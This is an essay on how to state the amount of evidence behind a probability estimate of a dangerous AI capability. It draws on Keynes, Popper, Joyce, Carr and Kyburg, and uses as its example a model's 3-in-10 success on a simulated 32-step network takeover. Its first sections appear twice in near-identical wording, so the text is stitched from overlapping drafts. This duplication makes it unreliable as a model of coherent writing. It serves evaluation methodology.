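# Expressing How Much Evidence Supports a Probability Estimate of a Dangerous AI Capability

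## Two estimates with the same probability and different evidence

People who assess AI systems often have to put a probability on a claim about a dangerous capability, meaning an ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as completing a network attack or helping to make a biological weapon. Two such probabilities can be equal even though one rests on a handful of trials and the other on a long record, and the number alone does not show the difference. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for more than a century about whether to state how much evidence supports an estimate, and how to do so.

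The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

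Suppose someone wants the probability that the April checkpoint would succeed on one more attempt. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which suggests a probability near 0.3. If the Institute had instead run 100 attempts and seen 30 successes, the natural estimate would still be about 0.3, but the evidence for it would be much stronger. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, a model with a true success rate of 0.5 would succeed three times or fewer in ten attempts about 17 per cent of the time, so the real result hardly excludes such a model. The chance that it would succeed 30 times or fewer in 100 attempts is only about 4 in 100,000. For a model with a true rate of 0.1, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts is about 7 per cent, and the chance of 30 or more in 100 is less than one in ten million.

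*Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) retells a nineteenth-century example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A bag holds red and black beans in an unknown proportion. Half the beans in a sample are red, and the sample contains either two beans or 1,000. Either sample would suggest that half the beans in the bag are red, but the larger one would justify more confidence in that estimate.

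April's ten attempts and May's shouldn't be pooled into nine successes in twenty, because they tested different checkpoints. The two scores alone also don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this network. If both checkpoints were equally able, and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, April's ten would include three or fewer of them about 18 per cent of the time. Better evidence that the model improved comes from the Institute's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the April checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

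A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a single probability between 0 and 1. The balance of evidence is which way the evidence points, and how decisively. The weight of evidence is how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. (Lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" for the balance, as Peden warns, and the double use has caused much confusion.) Information other than a count of successes can also add weight. The April checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts completed about 18 steps each. Someone who knows this has more evidence than someone who knows only that three of the ten attempts succeeded.

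The balance and weight of evidence both depend on the claim. For the claim that the next attempt will succeed, 3 successes in 10 attempts and 30 in 100 have the same balance but different weights. For the claim that the model's long-run success rate is below one half, the balance also differs, because 30 successes in 100 attempts favor the claim much more strongly than 3 in 10. Many disputes about "the strength of the evidence" arise because people have different claims in mind.

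### Keynes on the weight of arguments

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the distinction its standard form in a short chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes thought of a probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence, namely the degree to which the evidence justifies belief in the conclusion. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way, he wrote, we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He used the word "weight" for how substantial that basis is. Speaking loosely, he added, the probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, while the weight measures their sum.

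He wrote *a/h* for the probability of a conclusion *a* on evidence *h*, and V(*a/h*) for its weight. Two of his rules matter most for what came later:

- V(*a/hh₁*) > V(*a/h*), whenever the added evidence *h₁* is relevant to *a*.
- V(*a/h*) = V(*not-a/h*), because evidence that brings a claim nearer to proof or disproof does the same for its negation.

With these rules he could compare the weights of two arguments for the same conclusion when one has all the evidence of the other and more. He could rarely compare them otherwise. For example, a hundred attempts on a simulated network outweigh just ten of them, but his rules don't determine whether the hundred outweigh a report from twenty experienced network defenders. He did not believe that a general scale of weight exists.

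The rule that new relevant evidence always raises weight is closer to a definition than to a discovery about evidence. Suppose a test log contains one item that favours a claim and another that counts equally against it. Together they leave the probability unchanged, so the log would be irrelevant under a simple definition on which evidence is relevant if it changes the probability. Keynes wanted the log to count, so he adopted a stricter test of irrelevance, on which evidence is relevant if any part of it would change the probability. He said outright that calling evidence "relevant" means the same as saying that it increases weight. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later found a flaw in the stricter test, which Peden sets out. Any statement A entails "A or H", and learning "A or H" will nearly always raise the probability of H. A therefore counts as relevant to H whatever the two are about,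 so the existence of an undiscovered planet beyond Pluto becomes evidence bearing on dark energy. Anyone who wants to speak of the *amount* of relevant evidence needs a better account of relevance than Keynes had.

Keynes firmly rejected the view, held by some of his predecessors, that weight is the probability that a probability is correct. On that view, a figure based on much evidence is "more likely to be right". But if ten attempts support a probability of 0.3 and a thousand later attempts support 0.5, the later figure does not show that the earlier one was a mistake, because 0.3 is still what the ten attempts supported. Keynes also refused to equate weight with the "probable error", which measures how widely the likely values of a quantity spread around the most likely one. This spread often shrinks as evidence grows, which makes it a fair practical stand-in for weight, but it can also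 widen. If a quantity can be anything from 5 to 9, with 5 the most likely value, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7, the investigator knows more than before, but the remaining values are further apart on average.

Keynes was unsure how to use weight in practice. He thought it plausible that a person choosing between actions should consider weight as well as probability, but he could think of no clear example and did not feel sure that the theory had "much practical significance". Low weight could be a reason to collect more evidence before acting, but at some point more evidence is not worth the trouble, and he saw no principle for determining that point. Twenty chapters later, he asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, a question he found "highly perplexing". He now said that the completeness of the information seems relevant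 to practical decisions. He added that advice to get all the information one can does not solve the problem, because for some options little information can be had. Evaluators of cyber capabilities often face this limit, since they cannot test a model by letting it attack a working hospital.

### What weight measures

Keynes described weight in more than one way. Most of the chapter suggests that weight is the absolute amount of relevant evidence, but its opening paragraph speaks of a balance between "the absolute amounts of relevant knowledge and of relevant ignorance". In *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), the economist Jochen Runde argued that new evidence can lower weight on this relative reading, because a person may learn from it that there is far more to find out. Brekel (2022), in *A very confusing problem*, also prefers the relative reading, arguing that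 it best answers the statistician I. J. Good's criticisms of Keynes.

The late remark about completeness suggests another reading of weight. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde adopt it for scenario planning in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, where managers must rank causes of change by how uncertain they are. They reasonably treat completeness as similar to the relative reading, because if both use the same list of relevant matters, the share of the list that a person knows rises exactly when the ratio of known to unknown rises. The two readings differ when something other than the person's sense of her own ignorance determines the list. Derbyshire and colleagues cite an example from law, Alex Stein's definition of weight as the extent to which the evidence covers the facts necessary for a decision.

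All three differ in the following invented case. An evaluator wants to know whether a model could take over a small company's network unaided. She lists ten relevant questions, and her tests have answered four. The developer's release rule requires answers to five of the ten, and she has two of those. She then repeats the attack on a network with monitoring software. The model sets off alarms, which answers one more of her ten questions, but not one that the release rule requires. In the logs, she also finds four relevant questions that nobody had thought to list, such as how fast the staff react to an alarm at night.

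| Reading of weight | Before the trial | After the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute amount of evidence | 4 questions answered | 5 questions answered | rises |
| Knowledge relative to ignorance | 4 known, 6 unknown | 5 known, 9 unknown | falls |
| Completeness for the decision | 2 of the 5 required | 2 of the 5 required | none |

The questions are not all the same size, and Keynes would have objected to counting them as if they were. The directions of change do not depend very much on this assumption.

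Others have attacked the claim that weight always rises with new relevant evidence, using arguments that don't rely on lists. Peden reports a poker example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. You wonder whether another player holds a straight flush. Before you look at her, the composition of the deck gives you an exact probability of 40 in 2,598,960. Then you consider her face, her tone of voice and what you remember of her bluffing. All of that is relevant, but it leaves you less clear about the probability than you were before. Weatherson concludes that weight has fallen, and Peden agrees. A follower of Keynes can answer that the amount of evidence went up and only its definiteness went down. I think that answer is open to them, but it keeps the rule by making weight a poor guide to how well placed a person is to give a number.

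## Two estimates with the same probability and different evidence

People who assess AI systems often have to estimate the probability of a claim about a dangerous capability, meaning an ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as completing a network attack or helping to make a biological weapon. Two such estimates can give the same probability even though one rests on a handful of trials and the other on a long record. A reader can't tell this difference from the probability alone. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for more than a century about whether and how an estimate should also indicate how much evidence supports it.

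A test from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April, the Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had become the first to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A month later, the Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10.

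Suppose someone wants the probability that the April checkpoint would succeed on one more attempt. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which suggests a probability near 0.3. If the Institute had instead run 100 attempts and seen 30 successes, the natural estimate would still be about 0.3, but the evidence for it would be much stronger. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, a model with a true success rate of 0.5 would succeed three times or fewer in ten attempts about 17 per cent of the time, so the real result hardly excludes such a model. The chance that it would succeed 30 times or fewer in 100 attempts is only about 4 in 100,000. A model with a true rate of 0.1 would succeed three or more times in ten attempts about 7 per cent of the time, but the chance of 30 or more successes in 100 attempts is less than one in ten million.

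*Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) retells a nineteenth-century example from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A bag holds red and black beans in an unknown proportion. Someone might draw two beans and find that one is red, or draw 1,000 and find that 500 are red. Both samples suggest that half the beans in the bag are red, but it would be reckless to rely on the sample of two as much as on the sample of 1,000.

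May's ten attempts used a newer checkpoint than April's, so the two sets should not be combined into nine successes in twenty. The two scores alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this network. If both checkpoints were equally able, and nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, April's ten would get three or fewer of them about 18 per cent of the time. Better evidence that the model improved comes from the Institute's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the April checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

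A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a single probability. The balance of evidence is which way the evidence points, and how decisively. The weight of evidence is how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. Peden warns that lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance. Partial progress in failed attempts can add weight too. The April checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, which means that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. Someone who knows this has more evidence than someone who knows only that 3 of 10 attempts succeeded.

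The balance and weight of evidence both depend on the claim being assessed. For the claim that the next attempt will succeed, 3 successes in 10 attempts and 30 in 100 have the same balance but different weights. For the claim that the model's long-run success rate is below one half, the 100 attempts have more weight, and their balance also favors the claim much more strongly.

### Keynes on the weight of arguments

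The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the distinction its standard form in a short chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921. He thought of a probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence, namely the degree to which the evidence justifies belief in the conclusion. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way, he wrote, we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He described this as an increase in weight. Speaking loosely, he added, the probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, while the weight measures their sum.

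He wrote *a/h* for the probability of a conclusion *a* on evidence *h*, and V(*a/h*) for its weight. Two of his rules matter most here:

- V(*a/hh₁*) > V(*a/h*), whenever the added evidence *h₁* is relevant to *a*.
- V(*a/h*) = V(*not-a/h*), because evidence that brings a claim nearer to proof or disproof does the same for its negation.

With these rules he could compare the weights of two arguments when they share a conclusion and one includes all of the other's evidence and more, but rarely otherwise. For example, a hundred attempts on a simulated network outweigh the first ten of those attempts. His rules do not settle whether the hundred attempts outweigh a report from twenty experienced network defenders, and he did not think one can always say which of two bodies of evidence is larger.

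The rule that new relevant evidence always raises weight is closer to a definition than to a discovery about evidence. Suppose a test log contains one item that favours a claim and another that counts equally against it. Together they leave the probability unchanged, so the log would be irrelevant if evidence were relevant only when it changed the probability. Keynes wanted such evidence to count as relevant, so he adopted a stricter test of irrelevance, under which evidence is relevant if any part of it would change the probability. He said outright that calling evidence "relevant" means the same as saying that it increases weight.

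The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later found a flaw in the stricter test, as Peden explains. Any statement A logically entails "A or H", and learning "A or H" will nearly always raise the probability of H. A therefore counts as relevant to H whatever the two are about. For example, the existence of a planet beyond Pluto would count as evidence bearing on dark energy. Talking about the amount of relevant evidence requires a better account of relevance than Keynes had.

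Keynes was firmer in rejecting two accounts of weight. Some writers had treated it as the probability that a probability is correct, so that a figure with much evidence behind it is "more likely to be right". But if ten attempts support a probability of 0.3, and a thousand later attempts support 0.5, the later figure does not show that the earlier one was a mistake, because 0.3 is still what the ten attempts supported. Keynes also refused to equate weight with the "probable error", a measure of how widely the likely values of a quantity spread around the most likely one. This spread often shrinks as evidence grows, which makes it a fair practical stand-in for weight, but it does not have to shrink. Suppose a quantity could be anything from 5 to 9, with 5 the most likely value, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The investigator knows more than before, but the remaining values may lie further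 apart.

He thought it plausible that a person choosing between actions should consider weight as well as probability, but he found it hard to think of a clear example and was not sure that the theory had "much practical significance". The obvious use of weight is to prompt people to collect more evidence before acting, but at some point more evidence stops being worth the trouble, and he saw no principle for deciding where that point is. Twenty chapters later, he asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, and he found the question "highly perplexing". He now said that the completeness of the information seems relevant to practical decisions, and that advising people to get all the information they can does not quite solve the problem, because for some options the available information is necessarily small. Evaluators of cyber capabilities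 are often in that position, because they cannot test a model by letting it attack a working hospital.

### What weight measures

Keynes described weight in more than one way. In most of the chapter, it seems to be the absolute amount of relevant evidence. In the opening paragraph, however, he describes a balance between "the absolute amounts of relevant knowledge and of relevant ignorance", which makes weight relative. The economist Jochen Runde argued in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) that new evidence can lower weight, because it may show a person that there is far more left to learn than they had thought. Brekel (2022), in *A very confusing problem*, also prefers the relative reading, because it best answers the statistician I. J. Good's criticism of Keynes.

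The late remark about completeness suggests another reading of weight. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, adopt it for scenario planning, where managers must rank causes of change by how uncertain they are. They treat completeness and the relative reading as closely related, reasonably, because if both use the same list of relevant matters, the share of the list that a person knows rises exactly when the ratio of known to unknown rises. The two readings differ when something other than the person's sense of her own ignorance fixes the list. They cite a legal version from Stein, in which the list is the facts necessary for a decision and weight is the extent to which the evidence covers them.

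The readings give different answers in this invented example. An evaluator wants to know whether a model could take over a small company's network unaided. She lists ten questions that bear on this, and her tests have answered four. The developer's rule for releasing the model requires answers to five of the ten, and she has two of those. She then repeats the attack on a network with monitoring software and finds that the model sets off alarms. This answers one more of her ten questions, but not one that the release rule requires. From the logs, she also learns of four things that matter but that nobody had thought to list, such as how fast the staff react to an alarm at night.

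| Reading of weight | Before the trial | After the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute amount of evidence | 4 questions answered | 5 questions answered | rises |
| Knowledge relative to ignorance | 4 known, 6 unknown | 5 known, 9 unknown | falls |
| Completeness for the decision | 2 of the 5 required | 2 of the 5 required | none |

Counting questions as if they were all of one size is a fiction, of course, and Keynes would have objected to it.

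Another objection to the claim that weight always rises with new relevant evidence doesn't depend on lists. Peden reports a poker example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. You wonder whether another player holds a straight flush. Before you look at her, the composition of the deck gives you an exact probability of 40 in 2,598,960. Then you consider her face, her tone of voice and what you remember of her bluffing. All of that is relevant, but it may leave you with a less clear picture than before. Weatherson concludes that weight has fallen, and Peden agrees. A follower of Keynes can answer that the amount of evidence went up and only its definiteness went down. That answer preserves the rule but makes weight a poor guide to how well placed a person is to give a number.

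The relative reading also has a drawback, because it requires people to judge how much they do not know. Alberto Feduzi, in *On Keynes's conception of the weight of evidence*, argues that they can do so reasonably, even for "unknown unknowns", but grants that this yields no rational rule for when to stop collecting evidence. Derbyshire and colleagues add that such judgements are rough and comparative, and that people can often tell that a forecast for five years ahead leaves more room for surprises than one for next month. That seems right for AI capabilities, but it means two competent evaluators may disagree about weight with no obvious way to resolve it.

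### Two reasons to think that one number leaves something out

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, turned the problem into an objection to every theory that treats probability as rational belief. In Peden's version of the case, you know nothing about a coin, and your credence that some future toss will land heads is 0.5. You then receive a report of 3,000 tosses, of which exactly 1,500 landed heads, and your credence is still 0.5. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence, and it raises two difficulties. First, evidence is usually defined as relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, so the 3,000 tosses count as irrelevant to the next toss of the same coin. Second, the same 0.5 represents both having no evidence and having a great deal of evenly divided evidence. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the report leaves this one credence alone but changes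 many others, such as the credence that the next ten tosses will all land heads. They are right about that, but they concede that nobody can tell from the 0.5 alone how much evidence is behind it.

Popper's case concerns belief. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg found the same gap in people's choices, using two urns similar to ones Keynes had used. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other holds 100 balls, red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if you draw the colour you name. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, yet many prefer the known urn to the unknown one when betting on red, and also when betting on black. No single credence fits this pattern. Let *p* be the credence that a ball from the unknown urn is red. The preference on red requires *p* < 0.5. The preference on black requires 1 − *p* < 0.5, so *p* > 0.5. Critics reply that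 these people are making a mistake, as people do in other matters of chance, and the experiment alone cannot rule that out. It does show that many people respond to something besides the probability, and that this is related to how much they know about the urn.

### Randomness, ignorance and the claim being estimated

A probability of 0.5 can reflect randomness in the world or a gap in someone's knowledge. In an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which Derbyshire and colleagues repeat, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players thoroughly and expects chance to decide between equals. In the second, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, so the result is inevitable, but she does not know which is which. She may give each player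 a 50 per cent chance of winning in all three matches. More study would barely change her estimate for the first match, but learning which player is the professional would make her nearly certain of the result of the third.

For an AI capability, the difference can be large. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of breaking into a certain network, and an attacker can let it try ten times. If the 0.3 reflects randomness, so that each attempt is an independent draw, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If it reflects ignorance, with a 30 per cent chance that the model can always do it and a 70 per cent chance that it never can, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is still 30 per cent. The April results rule out the all-or-nothing case for "The Last Ones", since the same checkpoint both succeeded and failed there, but they do not rule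 it out for other networks.

Success on a test, success in the world and actual harm are separate claims, and a piece of evidence can have great weight for one and little for another. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive software that real ones often have, and the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger an alarm. The tests begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. From the April results, the Institute concluded that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The figure also applies to a single budget of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

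The imagined ninety extra attempts would add a good deal of support for the claim that the checkpoint succeeds on "The Last Ones" about three times in ten. They would add much less support for the claim that it could take over a defended company, because none of the attempts would face defenders. An estimate of harm also needs evidence about whether somebody with bad intentions would get access to the model and use it, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A report that gives "0.3" for any of these without naming the claim may lead readers to assume that the test results strongly support a claim they hardly bear on.

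Once the claim is clear, there are four competing views on how to express the difference in support. On the first, a person keeps a single credence and reports its resilience, meaning how little it would change if more evidence came in. On the second, she gives a range from the lowest to the highest probability that the claim receives in a set of probability functions that together represent her beliefs. On the third, her degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation can add up to less than one, and the shortfall can represent what the evidence leaves open. On the fourth, she states a probability and, separately, her confidence, meaning how well supported she thinks that probability is.

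## First view: keep one probability and report how stable it is

Someone who gives a model a 0.3 probability of succeeding on its next attempt also has many other credences, such as a credence that the next two attempts will both succeed and a credence that the second will succeed if the first does. Defenders of single probabilities hold that 0.3 expresses the balance of the evidence about the next attempt. They find the weight of that evidence in the other credences, which show how far the 0.3 would move if more evidence came in.

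Proponents of this view want to keep the single number because many existing methods for reasoning and making decisions use it. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, points to well-understood rules for how credences should fit together, change with new evidence and influence preferences. A company deciding whether to pay for extra safeguards can multiply the probability of an attack by the loss it would cause, and compare the result with the price of the safeguards.

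### The example with a uniform prior

The AI Security Institute recorded three successes in ten attempts on "The Last Ones". Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior, treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes that the attempts are independent and share one rate. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, she uses Bayes's theorem to update her distribution over the possible rates. The mean of the new distribution, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is her credence that the next attempt will succeed.

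| Record | Credence in the next success | Standard deviation of the distribution | Credence after one more success | Credence after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 0.333 | 0.13 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.304 | 0.045 | 0.311 | 0.301 |
| 33 in 100 | 0.333 | 0.046 | 0.340 | 0.330 |

The credences are a little above the observed rates because the uniform prior pulls them towards one half, though this effect weakens with more attempts. The first and third records both give a credence of one third, but one more success would raise the first credence about eight times as much as the third.

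The prior matters more when the evidence is thin. A sceptical colleague might start as if she had already seen eight failures. After 3 successes in 10 her credence would be 0.2, well below the evaluator's 0.333. After 33 in 100 it would be 0.309, and the two would nearly agree.

The evaluator's distribution over success rates is a second-order probability, a probability distribution over possible values of a probability. She still has a single credence that the next attempt will succeed, and she can report the spread of the distribution alongside it.

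### Resilience

The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined this stability precisely in 1977, under the name "resiliency". To calculate it for a credence in some claim, an evaluator lists other statements that might turn out true, then works out what the credence would become on learning each of them, or any combination that leaves the claim unsettled. The resilience is 1 minus the largest change. If the list contains only the result of one more attempt, the resilience of the evaluator's credence is 0.949 after 3 successes in 10 attempts and 0.994 after 33 in 100. A longer list would lower both figures, so a resilience figure means little without the list used to calculate it.

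*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) gives an example of how much a credence can leave out. A defective machine makes coins, of which 49 per cent have two heads, 49 per cent have two tails and 2 per cent are fair. The probability that a coin from this machine lands heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to 0.99. If the second toss then lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the probability returns to 0.5 and further tosses will not change it.

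Two tosses were enough to make that credence completely resilient because the coin's owner already knew so much about the machine, so resilience does not measure the number of observations. Someone who takes weight to mean the absolute amount of evidence can reply that facts about the machine are evidence too, but then she needs a way to count them.

Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, approached the matter through memory. He imagined a robot that reasons by probability and keeps every piece of evidence it has ever received, so that its calculations take longer and longer. Human brains summarise past conclusions and forget the details, and he wanted a definite way for the robot to do the same. His solution uses a special set of propositions. For a claim *A* and each number *p* between 0 and 1, the proposition *A*ₚ is such that anyone who accepted it would give *A* the probability *p*,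 whatever else she knew. The robot stores a distribution over these propositions. Its probability for *A* is the mean of that distribution:

P(*A*) = ∫ *p* · *f*(*p*) d*p*

where *f*(*p*) is the density the robot gives to *A*ₚ. *f* is narrow for a penny that someone has examined and found to be accurately made. For the claim that there was once life on Mars, it may be wide even if its mean is also one half. *The Ap Distribution*, an online introduction to the idea, describes it as "a way to give a probability about a probability". In the evaluator's case, the counts of successes and failures determine *f*, so she could throw away the order of the results and lose nothing relevant to the next attempt. She could not do that if she came to doubt that the attempts shared one success rate.

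### Reporting an expected revision

The physician Gregory Lewis applies the idea of resilience in his advice to forecasters. If your best guess is 0.37 but you are very unsure of it, he advises against writing "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely". Rounding discards information, and the error grows when others multiply your figure by further estimates. Rounding 12 per cent to 10 already introduces an error of one sixth. Lewis would keep the 0.37 and add how far you expect it to move after, for example, another hour of thought. Alternatively, you can add a standard error, or an interval for the figure that a better-informed forecaster would reach.

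The evaluator can calculate the expected revision from her distribution. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, she can report "0.33, and ten more attempts would typically move this by about 0.09". After 33 in 100, she would report the same probability with a typical change of about 0.01. Readers can see the difference, and can later check whether the revisions were as large as she expected.

A person who reports how stable her credence is cannot also expect it to rise on average, because if she did, she should raise it now. Lewis gives the example of a forecaster at 0.37 who expects an hour's thought to either double her credence to 0.74 or halve it to 0.185. She must consider 0.185 twice as likely as 0.74, or the average would not be 0.37.

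### Joyce's measure of weight

The philosopher James Joyce proposed a formula for weight in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), where he also separated weight from balance and from what he called specificity. His formula uses credences about objective chance, meaning a probability that belongs to the world and not to anyone's opinion. For a claim *X* and evidence *E*:

w(*X*, *E*) = Σₓ | c(Ch(*X*) = *x* given *E*) · (*x* − c(*X* given *E*))² − c(Ch(*X*) = *x*) · (*x* − c(*X*))² |

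Here c is the person's credence, Ch(*X*) is the chance of *X*, and the sum runs over every possible value *x* of that chance. Each squared term measures how far a possible chance lies from the person's credence in *X*, weighted by how probable she thinks that chance is. The formula adds up how much the evidence changes these weighted terms. Good evidence usually leads people to concentrate their credence on chances close to a single value, and further evidence then changes their credence less.

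Joyce's Four Urns case illustrates the formula. Jacob and Emily know that somebody has picked an urn at random from four. Each urn holds three balls: one urn has no blue balls, one has one, one has two and one has three, and the rest are green. Both start with a credence of one half that a ball drawn from the chosen urn will be blue. They then watch balls drawn from it with replacement. Suppose Jacob sees five draws, three of them blue, and Emily sees fifty, thirty of them blue.

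Both can now rule out the urn with no blue balls and the urn with no green ones. Jacob gives the urn with two blue balls a probability of two thirds. His credence that the next ball will be blue is therefore 0.556. Emily is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it is the urn with two blue balls, and her credence is 0.666. If the next ball were green, Jacob's credence would fall to 0.5, while Emily's would fall by less than 0.001. The standard deviation of the chance is 0.157 for Jacob and 0.010 for Emily.

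Joyce's formula gives Jacob's evidence a weight of 0.136 and Emily's 0.139. Emily's should be higher, but the gap is tiny given that she has ten times as many observations. Most of each weight comes from ruling out the two extreme urns, which both of them did as soon as they had seen a ball of each colour.

If Emily had seen 51 draws with 26 blue, her excess of blue would be one, like Jacob's. Once both colours have appeared, only the excess of one over the other affects the probabilities of the remaining urns, so she would have exactly his distribution. No formula that works from the initial and final distributions could give her evidence more weight than his, although she had watched ten times as many draws. A defender of resilience may accept this, since the next ball would move both of them equally. But resilience then measures how well the evidence has settled the chance, not how much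 evidence there is in Keynes's absolute sense.

### Carr's case for precise credences about unclear evidence

This method works well when the evidence is a count of successes. But much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from expert opinion, tests under artificial conditions and precedents that are only partly relevant, and it may be unclear what probability this evidence supports. Many philosophers, including Joyce, conclude that a rational person should then have a range of credences. Carr argues that the person can keep a precise credence in the claim and be uncertain which credence the evidence supports.

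Her argument uses a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Choosing exactly 0.44 over 0.78 seems arbitrary. But if the answer is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, Carr asks why the top should be 0.8 and not 0.80001. The evidence gives no more reason to choose a particular range than a particular number.

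One natural repair is to replace the range's sharp cutoffs with weights, giving more weight to probabilities that are more compatible with the evidence. But a rational person already has credences about how well her evidence supports various probabilities. Carr says these credences can serve the same purpose as the weights, so the repaired view becomes a complicated way of describing a person with precise credences. She does not claim that defenders of ranges have no other reply.

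Joyce made a sharper objection to precision. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and adopt a uniform prior. You must then assign a probability of exactly 17/101 to the coin landing heads fewer than 17 times in 100 tosses, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you really know enough to say that betting on the die instead would be a mistake. Carr answers that you don't, because a person can have that credence while doubting that her evidence justifies it. A credence of 0.5 in heads is also different from a belief that the chance of heads is 0.5. Someone with no information about the bias can have that credence while thinking that the chance is probably something else.

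Some of Carr's opponents hold that evidence itself can support a claim to no definite degree. Carr responds with an analogy. Suppose somebody promises to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and you arrive in trousers that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether they owe you the money, but it does not follow that they must pay you indeterminately. Carr argues that, in the same way, unclear requirements on credences need not amount to a requirement to have unclear credences.

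This reply is a good answer to the charge that anyone with a precise credence is pretending to know more than they do, but it helps less with weight. The evaluator with 3 successes in 10 may be quite sure that one third is the right credence on her evidence, and still have little evidence. A panel with 2,000 pages of conflicting test reports has a lot of evidence, and may have no idea what probability it supports. Reporting uncertainty about what the evidence supports therefore cannot replace reporting how much evidence there is. Carr also doesn't say which precise credence a person should have in the jellyfish case, because she thinks the person should withhold judgement about that, but an evaluator who must publish a figure still has to choose one.

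### The averaging objection

Critics say that only the mean of a second-order distribution matters for a decision. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility much of its modern foundation, admitted that people feel sure of some probabilities and unsure of others. According to *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, Savage found one use for this feeling. When a person's credences conflict, she can revise the ones she feels less sure of.

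Kyburg set out the algebra. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the probability functions that might be correct, and let PP(Pᵢ) be the second-order probability that Pᵢ is. A person's credence in any claim *A* then has to be the average:

P(*A*) = Σᵢ PP(Pᵢ) · Pᵢ(*A*)

If her credence were anything else, a bettor could exploit the mismatch. Under expected utility, she ranks each act by the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To include the second-order distribution, she would calculate an act's expected utility under each Pᵢ and then average the results. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so she gets the same figure as from P(*A*) alone. A ticket that pays £90 if the model's next attempt succeeds is worth £30 after either 3 successes in 10 attempts or 33 in 100.

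Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, because a single joint distribution over the Pᵢ and the outcomes can replace them. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) similarly treats higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations that follow entirely from the original model.

Pearl limits this result to bets on a single event. Bets on several events can differ in value between a short record and a long one, even when both give the same probability for a single event. After 3 successes in 10, the evaluator's probability that the next two attempts both succeed is 0.128, and after 33 in 100 it is 0.113. If an attacker can try ten times, the probability that every attempt fails is 5.5 per cent on the short record and 2.1 per cent on the long one. Anyone maximising expected utility should care about these differences.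 Kyburg can accept this, because the joint distribution contains them. His objection is that expected utility gives no reason to treat one isolated bet differently because the evidence behind it is thin.

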